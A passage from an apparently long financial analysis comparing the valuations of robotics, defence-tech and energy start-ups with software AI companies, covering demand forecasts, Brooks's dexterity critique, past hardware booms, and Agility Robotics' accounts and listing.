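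### Doubts about the demand forecasts

Forecasts of electricity demand vary a lot. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimated in December 2024 that data centres would use between 6.7% and 12% of the country's electricity by 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023. Their share would grow more than three times as much at the top of that range as at the bottom.

Some planned data centres are probably counted more than once, because developers often ask several utilities for a connection and build only where they get one first. Joe Dominguez, who runs Constellation, the largest owner of US nuclear plants, told investors in May 2025 that he thought forecasts of demand were too high, even though his company profits when customers expect power to be scarce. That summer the consultancy London Economics compared utilities' forecasts with chip production and found that American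 data centres would need about 90% of the world's new AI chips to use all the power the utilities forecast.

Data centres may also need fewer new power plants than their total consumption suggests. Researchers at Duke University calculated in 2025 that the US grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if those customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly consumption at peak times. This would help battery makers, whose products can cover the gaps, but hurt companies that hope to sell new reactors to data centres.

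Suppliers answer that they have signed contracts, not just forecasts. The AI labs' commitments support this, since Anthropic can't cancel most of its own. Suppliers also argue that people use more AI as it becomes more efficient. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, but its sales later broke records. More recently, Anthropic cut prices while its revenue kept growing quickly.

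So far the suppliers have been right about usage, but they can fail even when usage grows. Internet traffic rose rapidly throughout the dot-com crash, while telecoms companies that had laid too much fibre-optic cable went bankrupt, and shares in Corning, which made the fibre, fell by more than 95%. Engineers had also learned to send far more data through each fibre. AI chips are improving quickly too, so the companies that buy them could answer many more questions without buying many more chips.

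### Time and money compared with robotics

Three American companies that raised similar sums in July 2026 show how much the wait for revenue can differ. AlleyWatch's *The 12 Largest US Funding Rounds of July 2026* (2026) lists $300 million each for the chipmaker Etched and for Walden Robotics, which makes two-armed wheeled robots, and $370 million for Antares, which develops very small fission reactors. Walden, founded in 2026, can put a few robots in a warehouse and charge for their work while it improves them. Etched had nothing to sell until its chip worked, and it delivered its first rack about four years after its founding. Antares can't sell power until a reactor runs safely and the authorities permit the sale.

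Energy companies take the longest to bring a product to market. Fervo started in 2017 and opened its first commercial-scale plant nine years later. Helion, founded in 2013, will be at least 16 years old when its Orion plant reaches full power, well beyond a venture fund's ten-year life. However, investors can exit before a company has a product. Fervo listed on the stock exchange months before its Cape Station plant sold any electricity, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems has hired a finance chief who previously took the vaccine maker Moderna public. An early listing passes the remaining wait and much of the risk to new shareholders.

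Chip companies have the easiest route to growth once their first product works. Etched, for example, doesn't need its own factory because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes its chips. Power companies need far more money for each new plant, but a long contract with Google lets them borrow much of it instead of selling shares. Robot makers usually have neither advantage. They must pay for machines, installation and repairs, and few customers will sign a 15-year contract for a robot that may be obsolete in five years.

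Chip companies can lose their advantage too if they start renting out their machines, because they have to buy the equipment first and wait for their money instead of getting paid at once for a sale. Cerebras earned $141.9 million from cloud and other services in the third quarter, more than three times as much as a year earlier, while its hardware sales fell 29% to $68.9 million. In November, it was already looking at ways to finance its growth.

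Robotics has one clear advantage over chips and energy for an investor who has already invested in software AI, because demand for robots depends less on AI companies' spending. A warehouse that buys robots to save on wages can keep buying them even if OpenAI cuts its spending, provided the robots do enough work to pay for themselves.

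## The case that robotics is overpriced

Many people who know robotics well, including some who have spent their careers in it, doubt that robots will do enough paid work, soon enough, to justify what investors are paying. Few of them think the field is a dead end. They argue that a robot is much easier to demonstrate than to make reliable, that investors have put money in before customers have appeared, and that too many companies are competing for the same market.

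### Why a good demonstration can mislead

The most detailed technical argument is about humanoids and comes from Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, starts from the main selling point of humanoids, which is that they can take over a person's job without anyone rearranging the workplace. To do that, they need hands about as capable as a person's.

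Figure and Tesla hope to get there by training models on video of people at work. Other developers record people steering a robot by remote control. Neither method captures much of what a human hand feels through its roughly 17,000 touch receptors. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she took four times as long, though she could see as well as before.

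Investors often reply that language models also learned from raw data, to almost everyone's surprise, but Brooks says the data weren't raw. Speech recognition, for example, relied on decades of work by telephone engineers, who found out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. He expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

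This would explain why robots can look capable on video. Folding a towel takes little force, and an error of a centimetre or two does no harm. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson suggests harder tests, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. A viewer who sees a robot fold a towel may assume that hanging up the shirt is nearly as easy.

Brooks also thinks full-size walking robots are unsafe near people. If a robot doubles in every dimension, it becomes eight times as heavy, and its motors need at least eight times the energy to keep it balanced. If it falls, some of that energy goes into its flailing metal limbs. A company can fence the robot off, as factories do with industrial arms, but a robot that never shares a space with people has less need for a human shape.

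Recent results from robot foundation models, such as GEN-1's 99% success rate, count against the more pessimistic reading of Brooks. They don't refute him, because they come from a fixed set of tasks and he is writing about manual work in general. But a company can earn money from one well-paid task that requires little sense of touch. His argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that humanoids will soon replace most manual workers than against the narrower claim that robots can do a few jobs well.

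Brooks has a commercial interest too. His current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he writes that venture investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids will take over within two years. An earlier company of his, Rethink Robotics, sold thousands of robots that he counts as humanoids and closed in 2018 after raising about $150 million.

Humanoid companies received only about a tenth of robotics funding in 2025, so most of the sector would survive even if they all failed. Brooks's doubts about dexterity also apply to companies that sell software for robot hands, but they have little relevance to drones or self-driving excavators.

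### Money before customers

Robotics and physical AI companies raised $33.4 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *AI狂潮下一个风口来了！半年狂吸334亿美元，硅谷巨头争相入局，但泡沫警报也响了* (2026). People in the industry call some of the new investors "hardware tourists" because they have never invested in machines before.

Allen Zhu, an early investor in the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi, runs a firm, GSR Ventures, that spent several months in 2025 withdrawing from young embodied AI companies, Shen reports in *Chinese venture capital veteran Allen Zhu questions humanoid robots’ commercial value*. "Every humanoid robot can do somersaults, but where is the commercialisation?" Zhu asked. Other investors were not deterred, and within about a week two Chinese start-ups in the field, Tars and Spirit AI, announced new rounds worth hundreds of millions of yuan, according to KrASIA's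 *Bubble or breakthrough?*.

Selling is better evidence of doubt than talking, because the seller gives up any later gains. But it doesn't prove that Zhu thought the companies were worthless, since an early investor may sell just because the price is good.

Some robotics investors are also wary of humanoids. Fady Saad of Cybernetix Ventures, which invests only in robotics, sees no large market for them yet, according to TechCrunch's *The world is just not quite ready for humanoids yet*. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has questioned when anyone would prefer a humanoid to a person.

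Promised dates for humanoid robots have already slipped. Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would use its Optimus robots in its own factories by 2025 and make them for other companies by 2026. Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots* reports that none of the robots does meaningful work in Tesla's factories and that no outside customer has received one. Bain (2025) found that deployed humanoids mostly depend on close human supervision.

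Military customers have money, but they buy slowly. The armed forces can take years to order a weapon in quantity even if it works well, a delay known in the industry as the "valley of death". Garfinkle (2026), in *The defense tech boom has become a bubble*, gives the example of the drone maker Shield AI. Investors value it at $12.7 billion and it has military contracts, but it doesn't yet have a "program of record", a dedicated line in the Pentagon's budget that makes large, repeated orders much more likely.

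### Too many companies for one market

The best-known warning about defence start-ups came in June 2026 from Brian Schimpf, the chief executive of Anduril, the most valuable of them, who said that "there is a bit of a bubble". *Anduril CEO Brian Schimpf says economic warfare is the ‘new normal’* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that some companies were raising money at valuations of 50 or even 100 times their expected revenue. Schimpf thinks that in any fashionable field about 90% of the returns go to the top two companies, and that the rest have promised their investors growth they can't deliver.

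Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril and partner at the venture firm Founders Fund, went further that month. He said mid-stage defence start-ups were valued at 50 to 200 times revenue, while established defence companies trade at 2 to 2.5 times (Lazarus, 2026, *Anduril’s Trae Stephens says defense tech is headed for a shakeout*). If a start-up valued at 100 times revenue ends up at 2.5 times, its revenue has to grow 40-fold just to keep its valuation the same. At 50% growth a year, that takes about nine years, during which its investors earn nothing.

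Stephens says venture firms are pricing the field as if it will produce 20 Andurils. He blames the amount of money they have to invest. Funds compete to get into the same deals, and the easiest way to win is to offer a higher price. He expects many founders to keep going until their companies fail rather than sell for less than their last valuation.

Both men have an interest in lower prices. Anduril competes with these start-ups for contracts and engineers, and it could buy some of them for less if investors lost enthusiasm. Investors don't seem to have applied the warning to Anduril itself. They valued it at $61 billion in the spring and $90 billion in October, when it arranged for them to buy $1.3 billion of its employees' shares, according to *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (Dina, 2026). The October valuation is about 45 times Anduril's 2025 revenue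 of just over $2 billion, though sales more than doubled that year.

PitchBook's Ali Javaheri, who is not promoting a company of his own, told Garfinkle that military drones and battlefield AI look especially crowded. But he thinks it is too early to call the whole field a bubble, because the Pentagon is trying to buy faster and nobody knows yet how well that will work.

The humanoid field is also crowded. The data company Tracxn counts 121 humanoid makers worldwide, according to Foley & Lardner's *From Punchline to Platform*, while the Chinese government has warned of a bubble, with more than 150 makers in China alone. The counts conflict unless they define the field differently, but either is far more companies than any market is likely to support.

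Crowding can make most companies bad investments even if the sector as a whole does well. Suppose investors value 20 companies at $2 billion each, or $40 billion in total, and the companies are later worth $80 billion. If Schimpf's 90% rule holds, the top two are worth $36 billion each. The other 18 share $8 billion, so each has lost 78% of its value on average. Someone who bought an equal stake in all 20 has doubled their money, while most people who picked one company have lost most of theirs.

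### What happened to self-driving cars

Self-driving cars went through a similar boom about a decade earlier. In 2016 Ford promised a driverless taxi service by 2021. General Motors aimed for 2019, and Musk predicted in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. All three missed their dates. By October 2022 the industry had spent around $100 billion, according to a McKinsey estimate reported by Bloomberg Businessweek.

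Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed with about $3.6 billion in cash and other assets, closed that month. Its valuation had reached $12.4 billion the year before. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and moved engineers to driver-assistance features, which it could sell much sooner. Argo's cars could already drive themselves in several cities, but Ford no longer believed a profitable service was close.

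Cruise got further. GM bought it in 2016, investors valued it at $30 billion in early 2021, and by 2023 it was carrying paying passengers in San Francisco without a driver. In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

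Waymo survived, but it took eleven years to go from a Google project in 2009 to a fully driverless service open to the general public, which it launched in Phoenix in October 2020. Investors valued it at $126 billion in its February 2026 round.

The sceptics were right about the dates and about most of the companies, but wrong if they concluded that driverless taxis would never work. Waymo alone is now worth more than McKinsey's estimate of what the whole industry had spent by 2022, though that does not help investors in Argo. Alphabet owns most of Waymo and funded it from advertising income, with no outside investment until 2020. Few robot start-ups have an owner that can wait that long for a return.

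Robots may have an easier start than driverless taxis did. A taxi must be extremely safe on public roads before it can carry passengers without a safety driver, whereas a warehouse robot can earn some revenue while staff stand by to correct it. But Waymo had to master only driving, and companies that promise a humanoid for every manual job have a much broader task.

### Hardware companies that listed through SPACs

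The stock market had its own boom in unproven hardware companies in 2020 and 2021. Many of these companies listed by merging with a special-purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a listed shell that raises cash and then looks for a business to merge with. A SPAC normally sells its shares at $10 each. Companies that merged with one often published sales forecasts for years ahead, which is rare in an ordinary listing.

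The prices below are adjusted for reverse splits, in which a company combines several old shares into one new share. For example, Embark's buyer paid $2.88 a share, but each of those shares had replaced 20 old ones.

| Company | Product | Merged with a SPAC | What a $10 share was worth later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkshire Grey | warehouse robots | July 2021 | $1.40 (takeover by SoftBank, 2023) |
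| Embark | self-driving trucks | November 2021 | $0.14 (takeover, 2023) |
| Desktop Metal | metal 3D printers | December 2020 | $0.53 (takeover, April 2025) |
| Luminar | laser sensors for cars | December 2020 | almost nothing (bankruptcy, December 2025) |
| Aurora | self-driving trucks | November 2021 | about $4 (end of 2025) |
| Rocket Lab | rockets | August 2021 | about $70 (end of 2025) |

An investor who put $10 into each of the first five companies had about $6 left out of $50. Putting another $10 into Rocket Lab would have brought the total to $76 from $60, a gain of more than a quarter. Six companies are too few to show a typical return, and Rocket Lab is an unusually big success. But they show how much the judgment of a boom can depend on a single company, as it did with Waymo.

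Rocket Lab also shows that a fall in share price soon after a boom is only weak evidence that a company has failed. Its shares dropped below $4, and for a while it looked like another failure, but the shares later recovered.

Humanoid makers are now going public too. Agility Robotics agreed in June 2026 to list through a SPAC at a $2.5 billion valuation, PitchBook reported. China's Unitree listed in Shanghai in August, and its shares surged and then fell 45%. Zhu Feida, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University (SMU), said the company's commercial progress had fallen short of market expectations, although he considers its technology and the industry's potential real. Chinese regulators responded by tightening the listing rules for humanoid companies, according to Le Fil IA's *Les valorisations de la plupart des start-up de robotique vont baisser* (2026), a summary of reporting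 by The Information.

### Closures since the start of 2025

Some robot companies have failed during the current boom.

| Company | Product | Money behind it | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldebaran | small humanoids, NAO and Pepper | SoftBank paid about $100 million for control in 2012 | liquidated June 2025 | its later owner stopped funding it |
| Attabotics | warehouse robots | about $165 million raised | insolvent July 2025 | ran out of cash |
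| K-Scale Labs | open-source humanoids | about $4 million raised | closed November 2025 | could not raise another round |
| iRobot | robot vacuum cleaners | listed since 2005 | bankrupt December 2025 | debt, cheaper rivals and tariffs |
| Luminar | laser sensors for cars | nearly $600 million from its SPAC merger | bankrupt December 2025, assets sold in early 2026 | lost its main customer, Volvo |

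K-Scale had about $2 million in orders when it closed. It needed money to build those robots, but investors preferred other humanoid makers.

iRobot's failure is more awkward for investors who think hardware protects a company. It had sold tens of millions of robots that did useful work, and it had factories, suppliers and more than twenty years of data from people's homes. Chinese manufacturers still made comparable vacuum cleaners for less. Amazon had agreed to buy the company but dropped the deal in January 2024 because European regulators objected, which left iRobot with a loan it couldn't repay.

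It is too early to judge the current boom by these failures. All the companies except K-Scale predate the boom, and none had raised hundreds of millions of dollars from venture investors in the past two years. A start-up usually raises enough to last one and a half to two years, so many that raised money in 2025 will need more in 2027. As long as investors keep funding it, even a company with no customers can stay open.

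Not every disappointing robotics project ends in a loss. The salad chain Sweetgreen bought the kitchen-robot start-up Spyce in 2021 for at most about $70 million and later agreed to sell the unit for $186 million. Robots and Startups lists the sale in *1X, K-Scale, Gradient etc. Are humanoids ready for roll out?*.

### The forecast that funding would fade

Investment in humanoids rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. State of AI, a yearly report led by the investor Nathan Benaich, had predicted that investment would trail off as companies struggled to find a product that customers wanted. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* marks the prediction as a miss.

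The increase depended heavily on Figure, which raised more than $1 billion in September 2025. Without that round, funding would still have grown, but by less than 50% instead of doubling. Funding has kept growing since then. Humanoid start-ups raised more than $5 billion in the first four and a half months of 2026, according to PitchBook's *The limits of VC's humanoid bet* (2026).

State of AI explains that it had expected investors to wait until robotics companies had customers. Instead, investors were paying for the chance that robot foundation models would make embodied AI a platform, with one kind of machine doing many kinds of work. The report's doubts about the product may still prove right.

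A funding forecast is about what investors will do, but a company's value depends on what its customers will eventually pay. A rise in funding can't show that the sceptics are wrong about value, because prices also rise in a bubble. A fall wouldn't show that they are right either, since investors lost interest in self-driving cars in 2022, shortly before Waymo's service began to grow quickly.

The distinction matters less to an investor who can sell at the right time. Figure's valuation rose from $2.6 billion to $39 billion in 19 months, so an investor who bought at the first price and sold at the second would have received about 15 times the original investment, even if Figure never earned a profit. A venture fund that can't sell its stake still depends on the company finding customers.

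A high price can also be reasonable for a company that will probably fail. Suppose a robot maker has a 5% chance of being worth $1 trillion in ten years and is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected value then is $50 billion. An investor who wants a 15% annual return would pay about a quarter of that today, or $12 billion. If the chance is 1%, the fair price is about $2.5 billion. Brooks and the investors he criticises could agree on what robots can do now and still disagree about the price by a factor of five, if one side put the chance of success at 1% and the other at 5%.

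However, not every company can have that 5% chance. If all 121 humanoid makers Tracxn counts did, about six would succeed on average. If Schimpf is right that only two companies win most of a market, the average chance is below 2%. Investors who value many of these companies as likely leaders are together expecting more winners than there can be, even if each investor's case for a single company is plausible.

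Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm invests in robotics, seems to accept this. Le Fil IA reports that he expects a "ChatGPT moment" for robots within two years, but also expects more than half of today's robotics start-ups to be worth less in 2030 than they are now, while the survivors become far more valuable. His warning is more credible because he stands to lose if investors take it seriously. His forecast implies that most of the companies are overpriced, but the sector as a whole could still be cheap.

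## Valuation against revenue in robotics and software

Investors pay more per dollar of revenue for robotics companies than for software AI companies, at least among the few robotics companies whose revenue is public. In November 2026 the stock market valued Anthropic at about 20 times its run-rate revenue. Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid robot for warehouses and factories, went public that month through a merger that valued it at about 1,400 times its 2025 revenue.

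At that price, investors are paying for sales they expect in later years. In ION Analytics' *Agility Robotics tests public desire for humanoids at a discount*, Scott Stevens, founder of the investment firm Grays Peak Capital, says most robotics companies have too little revenue for the usual valuation methods. Buyers instead apply a multiple to forecast revenue, which he considers hard to rely on.

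### What investors pay per dollar of revenue

Anthropic's market value in the table comes from Dina's *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (2026), and its run-rate revenue comes from Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (2026). OpenAI's valuation is only a target for a private deal, and the company had already lowered that target, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). A dash means no recent revenue figure is available.

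| Company | Valuation | Yearly revenue | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robotics** | | | |
| Waymo | $126 billion (February 2026) | – | – |
| Anduril | $90 billion (October 2026) | just over $2 billion (2025) | about 45 |
| Figure | $39 billion (September 2025) | – | – |
| Skild AI | $14 billion (January 2026) | run-rate above $100 million (September 2026) | below 140 |
| Agile Robots | $8.5 billion (November 2026) | – | – |
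| Agility, merger price | $2.5 billion (June 2026) | $1.78 million (2025) | about 1,400 |
| Agility, stock market | roughly $2.1 billion (18 November 2026) | $1.78 million (2025) | about 1,200 |
| **Software AI** | | | |
| Anthropic | $1.6 trillion (20 November 2026) | run-rate about $81 billion (31 October 2026) | about 20 |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion sought (December 2026) | run-rate about $50 billion (end of September 2026) | about 25 |
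| Anysphere | $29.3 billion (November 2025) | run-rate above $1 billion (November 2025) | below 30 |

Established public software companies are valued much lower relative to revenue than any of these. Since 2022 they have typically traded at about four to seven times revenue.

A multiple depends heavily on the revenue period. Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, which would put its multiple at about 350. Anduril's multiple of 45 is also based on 2025 revenue. If its sales doubled again in 2026, its multiple would be about 22, only slightly above Anthropic's multiple on more recent revenue.

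Skild AI's valuation dates from January, eight months before its revenue figure. Investors in January probably paid more than 140 times revenue, because the company's revenue was presumably lower then.

Prices can also move a lot within days. Anthropic sold its IPO shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, or 19 times run-rate revenue. The shares rose 34% in their debut on 18 November (Wheatley, 2026, *After Anthropic prices IPO higher than expected, shares shoot up 34% in trading debut*). That raised the multiple to about 25, but by the end of the week it had fallen to 20.

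Some companies have no revenue figure, but we can calculate what they would need to match Anthropic's ratio of valuation to revenue. Waymo would need about $6.3 billion a year, Figure nearly $2 billion and Agile Robots about $425 million. To earn nearly $2 billion, Figure could rent out about 19,000 humanoids at $102,000 a year each, the price Agility plans to charge. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree sold just over a quarter of that number of humanoids in 2025.

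### Agility's accounts

Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, makes Digit, a robot that walks on two legs and carries boxes and bins. The company agreed on 24 June 2026 to merge with Churchill Capital Corp XI, a SPAC, and began trading on Nasdaq on 5 November. It is the first listed American company built entirely around humanoids, according to Rojas (2026), in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*.

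The merger forced Agility to publish its accounts, which its private American rivals do not have to do. The figures below come from its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, as 智东西's *开盘大涨近80%！美国人形机器人第一股来了* (2026) reports them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $310,000 | $1.78 million | $174,000 |
| Direct cost of those sales | $463,000 | $4.47 million | $3.89 million |
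| Research and development | $53.4 million | $91.6 million | $200 million |
| Net loss | $70.6 million | $138 million | $362 million |

Agility's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 72% lower than a year earlier, mainly because it sold some robots outright for about $500,000 in 2025 and made no similar sale in 2026. Without that sale, revenue in the first half of 2025 would have been about $120,000, so the rest of the business probably didn't shrink. But it was tiny in both years, and in 2026 Agility spent $22 on direct costs for every dollar of revenue.

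Most of Agility's $362 million loss was non-cash, including a large charge for share-based pay that grew partly because the company's valuation had risen. Its operations used $86.2 million of cash in those six months, or about $14 million a month, according to 易 (2026), in *美国版宇树，亏麻了*, an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu. On 30 June, the company had $14.7 million in unrestricted cash. Its management and its auditor, Grant Thornton, warned that it might not survive another year without the money from the merger.

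The $2.5 billion price is a pre-money value, according to Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm that worked on the deal. Dividing it by the 2025 revenue of $1.78 million gives the multiple of 1,400. Nearly two thirds of that revenue came from related parties (companies with ties to Agility, such as shareholders), according to 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026). The price was about 3,800 times the $650,000 that unrelated customers paid.

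### The $300 million order

Agility responds to these numbers by pointing to more than $300 million of orders for its next robot, Digit 5. The filings describe a single contract with one unnamed customer, which is also a related party, although *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger* (Deutscher, 2026) lists Toyota and the logistics company GXO among Agility's customers. The contract covers about 1,000 robots for three years each, and Agility would spread the work over four years.

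The customer doesn't have to take all 1,000 robots. Each batch depends on Digit 5 performing a particular job fast enough, and the two sides still have to agree on the speed for each job. Digit 5 is also unfinished. Agility plans to provide it to a first group of customers in the first half of 2027 and start general sales late that year. Stevens says he would give minimal weight to orders for a product still in development, and most customers in the industry, he says, can cancel at any time.

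钛媒体 also raises the concern that the customer gets 453 warrants for each robot it orders. These work like a discount, as Cerebras's warrants do, but the discount looks small and matters far less than the conditions on delivery. If each warrant buys one listed share, 453 shares at $10 are worth $4,530, or 1.5% of the roughly $300,000 that each robot should bring in.

If everything goes to plan, the contract will bring in about $75 million a year on average. The merger price is 33 times that, still well above Anthropic's multiple, which is based on revenue it already has. Agility's finance chief told investors in October that 2,500 robots would bring in about $250 million a year and 10,000 robots about $1 billion. The merger price is 10 times the first figure and 2.5 times the second. But he added that there was "no deployment date attached", and an investor should pay much less for the $1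 billion if it takes eight years to arrive than if it takes three.

### Why most SPAC shareholders took their money back

When Agility announced the merger, it expected to raise more than $620 million, including about $424 million that Churchill held in a trust account. By 30 October, shareholders had withdrawn 61% of the trust, leaving about $164 million. The total came to $465 million, made up of the remaining trust money, $201 million from investors led by the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, and $100 million from a private round that closed after the announcement. Without that round, the total would have been $365 million.

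Losing most of the trust is normal for a SPAC, even though it looks like a sign that investors lack confidence in the deal. A SPAC keeps the cash from its $10 shares in a trust that holds safe investments such as government debt. Once it has found a company to merge with, each shareholder can keep the shares or return them for $10 plus interest. SPACs usually sell their shares together with warrants, and shareholders who take the refund can keep the warrants.

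Many SPAC investors are funds that never plan to own the merged company. They want the interest and a free chance to profit from the warrants. They take the refund if it is worth even a few cents more than the market price, whatever they think of the business. In many of the mergers that followed the SPAC boom of 2020 and 2021, investors took back more than nine tenths of the cash.

More than 84% of the votes cast were in favour of the merger, Rojas reports, even though shareholders had already withdrawn most of the money. A shareholder has reason to vote yes and still ask for a refund, because warrants become worthless if a SPAC never completes a merger.

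Low withdrawals aren't a good sign either. Luminar kept nearly all of its SPAC's cash in 2020 but went bankrupt five years later. SPAC shares traded well above $10 during the boom, so hardly anyone had a reason to ask for $10 back.

Agility's withdrawals therefore show only that most shareholders didn't expect to sell their shares for clearly more than the refund. This is some evidence against a value of $10 a share, but little evidence about whether Agility's robots will succeed.

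The withdrawals made the merger a worse deal for Agility. A SPAC's founders receive shares for almost nothing and can keep them even if the other shareholders withdraw. Churchill Capital Corp XI's *Form 10-K for the Fiscal Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026) lists 41.9 million ordinary investors' shares and 13.8 million founders' shares. If no one had withdrawn, the trust would have contributed about $7.60 per share, counting both groups. About 16 million investors' shares remained after the withdrawals, so if the founders kept all of theirs, Agility received about $5.50 per share, compared with the $10 at which it had priced its own shares.

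The smaller sum also gives Agility less time. Its finance chief assumed it would spend $175 million on research, sales and administration in 2026. The parts for 1,000 Digit 5 robots would cost another $150 million, and Agility has to pay for them in advance because it rents the robots out. After building them, it could keep spending at the 2026 rate for less than two years, not counting what the robots earn.

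### The share price since 5 November

News reports differ widely on Agility's opening price on its first day of trading. Rojas reports $11.26, while 智东西 reports $5.95, up 19% from the previous day's close of $5.

The lower figure, $5.95, was most likely the price of Agility's warrants, which trade separately under a similar code. It can't be the price of an ordinary Agility share. The share's lowest price that day was $8.40, according to 易, and it closed at $11.51, up 2.22%. FinancialContent's *Agility Robotics, Inc*, a page of market data, shows that the share had never traded below $6.54 before 18 November.

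The higher figure is about right but may not be the exact opening price. A rise of 2.22% to $11.51 means that Churchill's shares had closed at $11.26 the day before. The first trade could have been at that same price, or Rojas may have mistaken the previous close for the opening price.

By the afternoon of 18 November the share price was $6.94, 40% below its first close and 31% below the $10 that Foxconn and others paid for shares alongside the merger. Shareholders who took the refund had done much better than those who kept their shares. On 24 November *Agility Robotics* (2026), an article on the German financial site finanzen.net, still described the share as under pressure, although analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen thought it could rise by about 160%.

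At $6.94 a share, Agility's roughly 300 million shares, including those it issued in the merger, were worth about $2.1 billion. Only about one share in twenty belonged to Churchill's remaining public investors, and the other holders usually have to wait months before they can sell. The 5.65 million shares traded on the first day were about a third of what the public owned. With so few shares available, a small number of buyers or sellers can move the price a lot. The price could fall further if the other holders want to sell when their waiting period ends.

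Even so, the fall in the share price is better evidence about Agility's value than the withdrawals are. Someone who sells at $7 thinks the share is worth less than that, but someone who takes a refund of just over $10 may have thought it was worth $9.

### Unitree's listing in Shanghai

Unitree, which makes humanoids and robot dogs, listed on Shanghai's technology market in August 2026. It is profitable and a much bigger business than Agility. UBTech, a third humanoid maker, has been listed in Hong Kong since December 2023. The table converts 易's figures for the two Chinese companies at 6.67 yuan to the dollar.

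| January–June 2026 | Agility | UBTech | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $174,000 | $190 million | $173 million |
| Change from a year earlier | −72% | +104% | about +49% |
| Net result | loss of $362 million | loss of $51 million | profit of $41 million |

Unitree's revenue was about a thousand times Agility's. If Unitree were valued at 1,400 times its 2025 revenue, it would be worth about $350 billion, more than Waymo, Anduril and Figure combined.

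Its sales grew faster after the listing. In the third quarter they rose 70% from a year earlier to 665 million yuan, bringing the nine-month total to 1.82 billion yuan, or about $270 million. Net profit for that nine-month period was 387 million yuan, or 21% of revenue.

Unitree's official profit for the nine months was 271% higher than a year earlier, but its profit without one-off items fell by 19%. The two percentages imply that one-off costs reduced the 2025 result by roughly 325 million yuan, which made the 2026 result look much better by comparison. Profit without one-off items fell because Unitree nearly tripled its research spending. In the third quarter, even the official profit fell, by 17%.

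Unitree's third-quarter revenue annualizes to about $400 million. Anthropic's market value is 23.5 times its revenue on the same basis, so a market value above $9.4 billion would make Unitree more expensive than Anthropic relative to revenue. Unitree's shares surged after the listing and then fell 45%, so which company is more expensive can depend on the week of the comparison.

Research and education made up 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and industrial uses only 9%. A university that buys a humanoid doesn't need it to save wages, so these sales are weak evidence of the demand that investors in Figure or Agility hope for. Demand from universities and laboratories is also limited.

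The robots are also cheap. Unitree sold 5,215 humanoids in 2025 for a total of 868 million yuan, or about $25,000 each. UBTech's revenue per full-size humanoid, including installation and related services, was about $96,000 in the first half of 2026. It delivered 921, about 11% fewer than in the previous six months, but its humanoid revenue was more than 15 times that of a year earlier.

### What Figure would have to earn

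Figure's $39 billion valuation is almost 16 times Agility's merger price, although customers already pay for Agility's robots. Apptronik, another private American humanoid maker, raised money at a valuation of more than $5 billion. Stevens considers Agility slightly weaker than both in its deployments, technology and finances, and he notes that private companies usually fetch higher prices than listed ones. These differences could explain why Apptronik is valued at twice as much as Agility, but they can't easily explain Figure's much higher valuation.

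Even without knowing Figure's revenue, one can estimate how big the company must become for its latest investors to do well. Suppose they want a return of 25% a year for eight years, a reasonable target for such a risky investment.

1. Money that grows 25% a year for eight years multiplies 5.96 times, so the $39 billion has to become about $232 billion by September 2033.
2. By then Figure might be a mature company that trades at five times revenue, like many established software companies. It would need revenue of about $46 billion a year.
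3. At Agility's planned rent of $102,000 a year, that means about 456,000 robots at work for paying customers.

Anthropic's run-rate is already well above $46 billion, so a young AI company can reach that revenue. But Figure would have to build and maintain robots to earn it. Agility expects a robot to last about five years, so a fleet of 456,000 would need about 91,000 new robots a year to stay the same size. Agility's Oregon factory could make 10,000 a year at full planned capacity.

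The result depends a lot on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the others.

| Assumption | Robots needed |
|---|---|
| Original calculation | 456,000 |
| Figure trades at 20 times revenue, like Anthropic now | 114,000 |
| Investors accept 15% a year | 234,000 |
| Later investors own 30% of Figure by 2033 | 651,000 |
| The rent falls to $30,000 a year | 1,550,000 |

A higher revenue multiple would help Figure's case most. If revenue is still growing very fast in 2033, buyers may well pay 20 times revenue, and 114,000 robots would be enough. But those buyers would then be relying on further fast growth, as today's investors are, and returns must eventually come from the robots' profits.

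Figure will almost certainly have to raise a lot more money to build robots on this scale, and the original calculation ignores the new shares that later investors would get. If those investors end up with 30% of Figure, the whole company has to be worth $332 billion for today's shareholders' 70% to be worth $232 billion.

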